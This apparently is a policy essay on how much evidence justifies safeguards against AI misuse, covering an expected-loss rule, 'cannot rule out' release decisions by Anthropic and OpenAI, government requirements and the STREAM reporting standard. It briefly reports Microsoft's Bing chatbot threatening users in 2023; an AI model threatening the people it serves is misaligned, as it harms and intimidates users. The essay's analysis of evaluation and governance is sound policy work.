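People remember the warnings that came true. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* now seems prescient because it described personalised phishing, but it also included a scenario in which a cleaning robot assassinates a finance minister. The researchers offered the robot scenario as an illustration, not a firm prediction, but anyone who judges the report only by its phishing scenario will overestimate its foresight.

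Selective histories can greatly distort the apparent success rate of warnings. If experts issue 100 warnings and ten come true, their success rate is 10%, but a history that covers all ten successes and only two memorable failures would suggest 83%. Famous failures can cause the opposite error, as when someone cites only GPT-2 to argue that AI companies always exaggerate the dangers of their models. The histories of GPT-2 and the NCSC's forecasts have the same weakness as evidence, because both are unusually well documented and neither is a random sample.

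A public register would help if forecasters entered each warning before the outcome was known, with a date, a probability and the signs it was based on. Someone would then have to record what happened, including the many cases where no misuse followed.

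## How much evidence justifies acting

Two officials might agree that there is a 1% chance that a fraud group will use Model M to cause enormous losses, yet disagree about whether to restrict the model. Only evidence should change their estimate of the probability, but the decision also depends on how large the losses would be, how much of them a restriction would prevent, and what drawbacks it would have. Someone who doesn't separate the estimate from the decision may understate the probability because they dislike the restriction, or overstate it because they fear the harm.

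### The expected-loss rule

Let p be the probability of a harm within some period, L the loss if it happens, s the share of that loss that a measure would avert, and C the cost of the measure. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss falls to p(1 − s)L, but someone has to pay C whether or not the harm would have happened. The measure is worth taking if it lowers the total, which means:

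p × L × s > C

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would avert half of a $10 billion loss. It is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above 0.2% ($10 million ÷ $5 billion), so it can be justified even when the harm is very unlikely.

More research helps with this decision only if it could move the estimated probability across 0.2%. If a developer puts the risk at 5% and no likely result could lower that estimate below 1%, the developer can adopt the safeguard without waiting for another study.

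The share of the loss that a safeguard averts matters as much as the probability of the loss. If fraudsters could switch to an equally good open-weight model, the safeguard might avert only 1% of the loss, and the probability needed to justify it would rise from 0.2% to 10%. Marginal risk therefore affects the decision even when everyone agrees on how dangerous the misuse is.

### What the rule leaves out

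Forecasters rarely have a single probability. Suppose they think the risk this year is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The average is about 0.5%, so the rule still favours the safeguard, with an expected net gain of about $15 million. A wide range makes research more valuable, but it is not in itself a reason to wait. A study that revealed the true figure would save the developer a wasted $10 million half the time, so it would be worth up to about $5 million. But if the study takes a year and the developer waits for it without the safeguard, it forgoes the expected $15 million gain. The better plan is to adopt the safeguard now, run the study, and drop the safeguard if the risk turns out to be low.

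That plan works only for decisions that people can reverse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that no one can do much to recall a model once its weights are widely available, and suggests that developers first offer the model through their own service to learn how people use it. Developers can use the rule to decide whether such a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a year's delay would cost $20 million, and publishing the weights has a 5% chance of leading to $1 billion of misuse. The expected loss is $50 million, so the delay is worth its cost only if a year of monitored use has a better than 40% chance of revealing the danger in time to prevent the misuse.

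The rule also adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats their distribution as a market failure, since many of the harms fall on third parties and a company that delays a release may lose customers to a less careful rival. If lawsuits would make the developer pay only 2% of the $10 billion, the safeguard is worth its cost to the developer only if the probability of harm is above 10%. The threshold for society is still 0.2%, and this gap is an argument for regulation or stronger liability.

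Safeguards also impose costs on legitimate users. If the $10 million safeguard costs them another $90 million in blocked or delayed work, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 2%. In cybersecurity, restrictions can even weaken defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the company's checks on its most capable hacking model may interrupt legitimate work, including efforts to find and fix security flaws. If those flaws then stay open longer, the safeguard prevents less of the loss than it seems to. One remedy is to exempt vetted users, although vetting adds costs and can favour established institutions.

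Finally, the rule treats one loss of $10 billion as equal to a thousand losses of $10 million. A society might absorb the thousand smaller losses but never fully recover from the large one. Many people would therefore give the large loss extra weight, but how much is a value judgement that testing a model can't settle.

### The "cannot rule out" standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it did not know were necessary. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, the policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that level of capability.

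Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on some proxy tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. This evidence did not show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, did not meet this standard, because Anthropic judged that it had not come close to the level of concern.

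The added protections were fairly narrow. Filters screened for a limited class of information about biological weapons, a bounty scheme paid people who found ways around the filters, and security controls made the weights harder to steal. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that they were unnecessary for Opus 4.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as though it could. On one set of virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, but on ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, compared with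 an average of 1.5 for the older o3. Experts who tried the agent saw substantial potential to help people with laboratory experience, but also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI argued mainly that recent improvements, each of which might look minor, could together carry a model over the threshold. A company that acted only when a model was much more dangerous than the last might therefore never act. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who thought releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI soon applied the same reasoning to a version of GPT-5.

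The "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on whoever says that a model is safe. Two stricter standards put it on whoever says that the model is dangerous:

| Standard | What triggers safeguards | What happens if the evidence is unclear | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot rule out | Tests fail to show that the model is safely below a danger level | The developer adds safeguards | Restricting a harmless model |
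| Demonstrated uplift | A comparison shows that the model makes people materially better at a harmful task | The developer releases the model without them | Missing an effect that the study was too small to detect |
| Observed harm | Investigators document misuse that hurt someone | The developer releases the model without them | Acting too late for the first victims |

A demonstrated-uplift standard would not have required the extra safeguards for Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, given the evidence the companies had. The Amazon trial of simulated attack plans used this kind of standard.

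Saying that a risk "cannot be ruled out" doesn't specify its probability, which could be one in a million or one in three. Under the expected-loss rule, the phrase is more useful if it means that the developer cannot show the probability to be below the level at which the safeguard's expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks. For a filter with few drawbacks, that level is very low, so reassuring tests will seldom show that the risk is below it. The level is much higher for a permanent ban, so being unable to rule out the risk is a poor argument for imposing one.

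The standard can also leave a company unable to show that a risk is either low or high. Anthropic (2026) describes such a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a danger level would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made a weak case. It rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI considers honesty about such limits better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that rivals will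 use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In computer security, OpenAI resolved a similar uncertainty within weeks. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, further tests had convinced the company that Astra was at that level, partly because the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in well-protected software. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

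The August precaution was therefore correct, according to OpenAI's later assessment. But one case is weak evidence of how often such precautions are correct. Astra's abilities were also easier to check than a novice's chances of succeeding in a laboratory, because testers could see whether the model's attacks worked.

### What governments require

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines (NIST AI 800-1, January 2025) defines misuse risk much as the expected-loss rule does, by combining the probability of a harm with its size. For each threat model, developers should estimate both, compare their language model with tools that attackers already have, and account for obstacles such as the difficulty of getting materials. The draft also advises leaving a margin of safety, and making it larger when a risk is more severe or less certain.

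Each recommended practice comes with a list of things for developers to document, including the tests and their limitations, the evidence that safeguards work, and the grounds for judging the remaining risk acceptable. One item is a comparison of past risk assessments with what happened after similar models came out, which would make forecasts more accountable.

Critics of the first draft, from 2024, objected that it put too much responsibility on a model's original developer and paid too little attention to marginal risk. The second draft describes roles for cloud providers, hosting sites and others, and applies only to the risk that a model adds. It is still open to the objection that the guidelines are voluntary and each organisation chooses its own tolerance for risk. If one company accepts an annual risk of 0.1% and another accepts 1%, the first would reject a model with a risk of 0.5%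 and the second would accept it, and both could be following the draft fully. A single national figure would remove that inconsistency, but the institute would have to defend it with estimates that are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

The European Union's binding AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. As Emmerson and colleagues point out, the law does not specify which tests provide meaningful evidence. The voluntary code of practice lists four risks that developers must cover (weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control) and sets conditions for the testers. A developer that signs the code may release a model only after judging its risks acceptable, but the developer defines and justifies its own criteria for "acceptable".

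California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on disclosure. Both require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. California also requires a report with each new advanced model, summarising the developer's risk assessments and disclosing how far outside evaluators took part. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's law, in effect since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident. From January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

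Neither state law sets a probability of harm above which a developer must hold a model back. A developer with a lax but well-documented standard could comply. The laws still have some effect, because regulators, employees and journalists can compare a company's conduct with the standard it publishes.

### The evidence dilemma

Choosing between acting too early and waiting too long is harder because evidence often arrives slowly, for reasons the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Researchers cannot yet measure models' dangerous abilities reliably. Developers know what went wrong in training and how their models did in internal tests, but they have commercial reasons not to share this information. Outsiders can't repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Models also improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years, so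 a government that waits for firm evidence about one model may get it only after people have started using the next.

The dilemma is sharpest for a government that can only ban a model or do nothing. It is milder if some measures produce evidence themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explores three such measures in response: public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents, like the one doctors use to report the side effects of drugs. These measures would be useful whether the danger turned out to be large or small, because either finding would improve later decisions.

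### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies to address it. They proposed four steps: classify the risks, study the marginal risk of each, classify the possible policies, and plan which policies would suit which circumstances. They also called for more testing, monitoring and incident reporting.

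This caution is reasonable because a law aimed at the wrong danger can burden useful research and leave the real danger untouched, and repealing it may take years. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further. They argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful without past data to calibrate them, and that governments should not act on such estimates.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard can prevent people from getting the evidence needed to meet it. If a government does not require disclosure until someone has shown serious harm, the records that could show it stay inside the companies. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it.

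They also argue that the available evidence is biased. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and some of them work for companies that regulation would affect. New kinds of disaster have no record at all. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and the record looked good until then. (By the calculation behind the rule of three, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%, so engineers who took comfort from them were also misreading the evidence.)

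Casper and colleagues' most pointed argument is that opponents of action on tobacco and climate change used nearly the same words as today's opponents of AI regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues add that five of *A Path*'s 17 authors had company ties that the article did not list. A later note acknowledged that some of them had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies.

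This history shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that today's demand is an abuse. People have surely also demanded evidence of harm from technologies that proved harmless, and those cases are easy to forget. Similarly, a financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, though readers should have known about it and it is a reason to check the argument more carefully.

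The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and co-authors reserve the high standard for measures that are hard to undo, and were willing to investigate disclosure rules. Casper and colleagues object most strongly to postponing disclosure, and call evidence "indispensable". They dismiss the four steps mainly because it is unclear what would count as completing them. Bommasani and Casper have since both written for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The two groups still seem to disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it goes beyond disclosure, and about how often people use the phrase "evidence-based" to resist disclosure too.

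Two recent California bills illustrate the difference. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers who failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. In his veto message, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He signed SB 53 a year later. There was still no AI-enabled catastrophe on record, and the evidence of mass-casualty misuse had not become much stronger, but the new law required less of developers.

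### STREAM and the checking of results

Disclosure helps only if companies publish the details that readers need. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, which they developed with advice from 23 experts. Bommasani is one of the co-authors. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Examples of what a report should include |
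|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The threat model, and which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, who wrote the marking scheme, and how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards in force, and the methods for getting its best performance |
| Model's results | Average and best scores, the number of runs, and the uncertainty |
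| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or why there was none |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, and any notable disagreement about it |

A reader can give each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing. The request for "rule in" and "rule out" scores is especially useful because a developer that sets them in advance can't later decide that a worrying result was reassuring. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on an easy test will count as strong evidence that the model lacks a skill. A higher score will count as only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and will lead to more tests.

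Small details can change what a score means. While the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the model apparently stopped carrying out long searches and began answering after a few seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two tests then fell below those of the older o3. If OpenAI's system card had not reported this change, a reader might have concluded that the new model was less capable than o3.

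Selective reporting can weaken a result even if every published number is correct. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A test gives a clean result for 90% of models that lack the ability, but also for 30% of models that have it. One clean result lowers the chance to about 8%. But if a company ran three such tests, each with independent errors, and published only a clean one, the chance falls only to about 14%, because a model with the ability would get at least one clean result about two-thirds of the time. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the company ran can't tell which figure applies.

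If publishing certain details would help an attacker, STREAM lets the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the public report that it has seen the information. This is a reasonable compromise as long as the body has the expertise and freedom to object.

STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a badly designed test could earn full marks. Someone still has to examine the design, preferably someone the developer didn't choose. GovAI notes that Anthropic's new risk reports rely largely on the company's own account. An April 2026 revision of the policy lets the trust that oversees Anthropic request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This makes the process more independent, though it is still internal to the company's governance.

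### Matching the measure to the evidence

A developer or government usually has several measures to choose from. This table applies the expected-loss rule to four of them, with invented costs and effects and a possible loss of $10 billion:

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Worth it, compared with doing nothing, above | Worth it, compared with the row above, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
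| Publish test results and report incidents | $1 million | 10% | 0.1% | – |
| Add filters and monitoring | $10 million | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Limit access to vetted users | $500 million | 75% | 6.7% | 20% |
| Withdraw the model | $2 billion | 95% | 21% | 75% |

The last column is the better guide because it shows only what each measure adds to the next cheaper one. At a probability of 10%, limiting access looks worthwhile compared with doing nothing. But if filters can already avert half of the loss, limiting access adds too little to justify the extra $490 million unless the probability exceeds 20%. An advocate of a strict measure can make it look better by leaving cheaper ones out of the comparison.

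The measures in the table call for different kinds of evidence. Ambiguous test results can justify disclosure and filters on a narrow subject, as in the Opus 4 decision. Limiting everyone's access requires more evidence, such as a controlled trial that shows material uplift, or separate investigations that find capable groups already trying to misuse the model. A long or permanent withdrawal requires strong evidence about several links between intent and harm, including evidence that attackers couldn't just use another model. If the possible loss were $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, every threshold in the table would be a hundred times lower, so weaker evidence could justify the same measures.

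The evidence needed to justify a decision depends on whether it can be reversed, as well as on how much harm it could do if wrong. A temporary pause can rest on weaker evidence than a permanent ban of the same model, provided that someone sets a date for new tests and lifts the pause if the results are reassuring. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, so a developer who plans to publish them should have stronger evidence of safety than one who plans to offer the same model through a monitored service.
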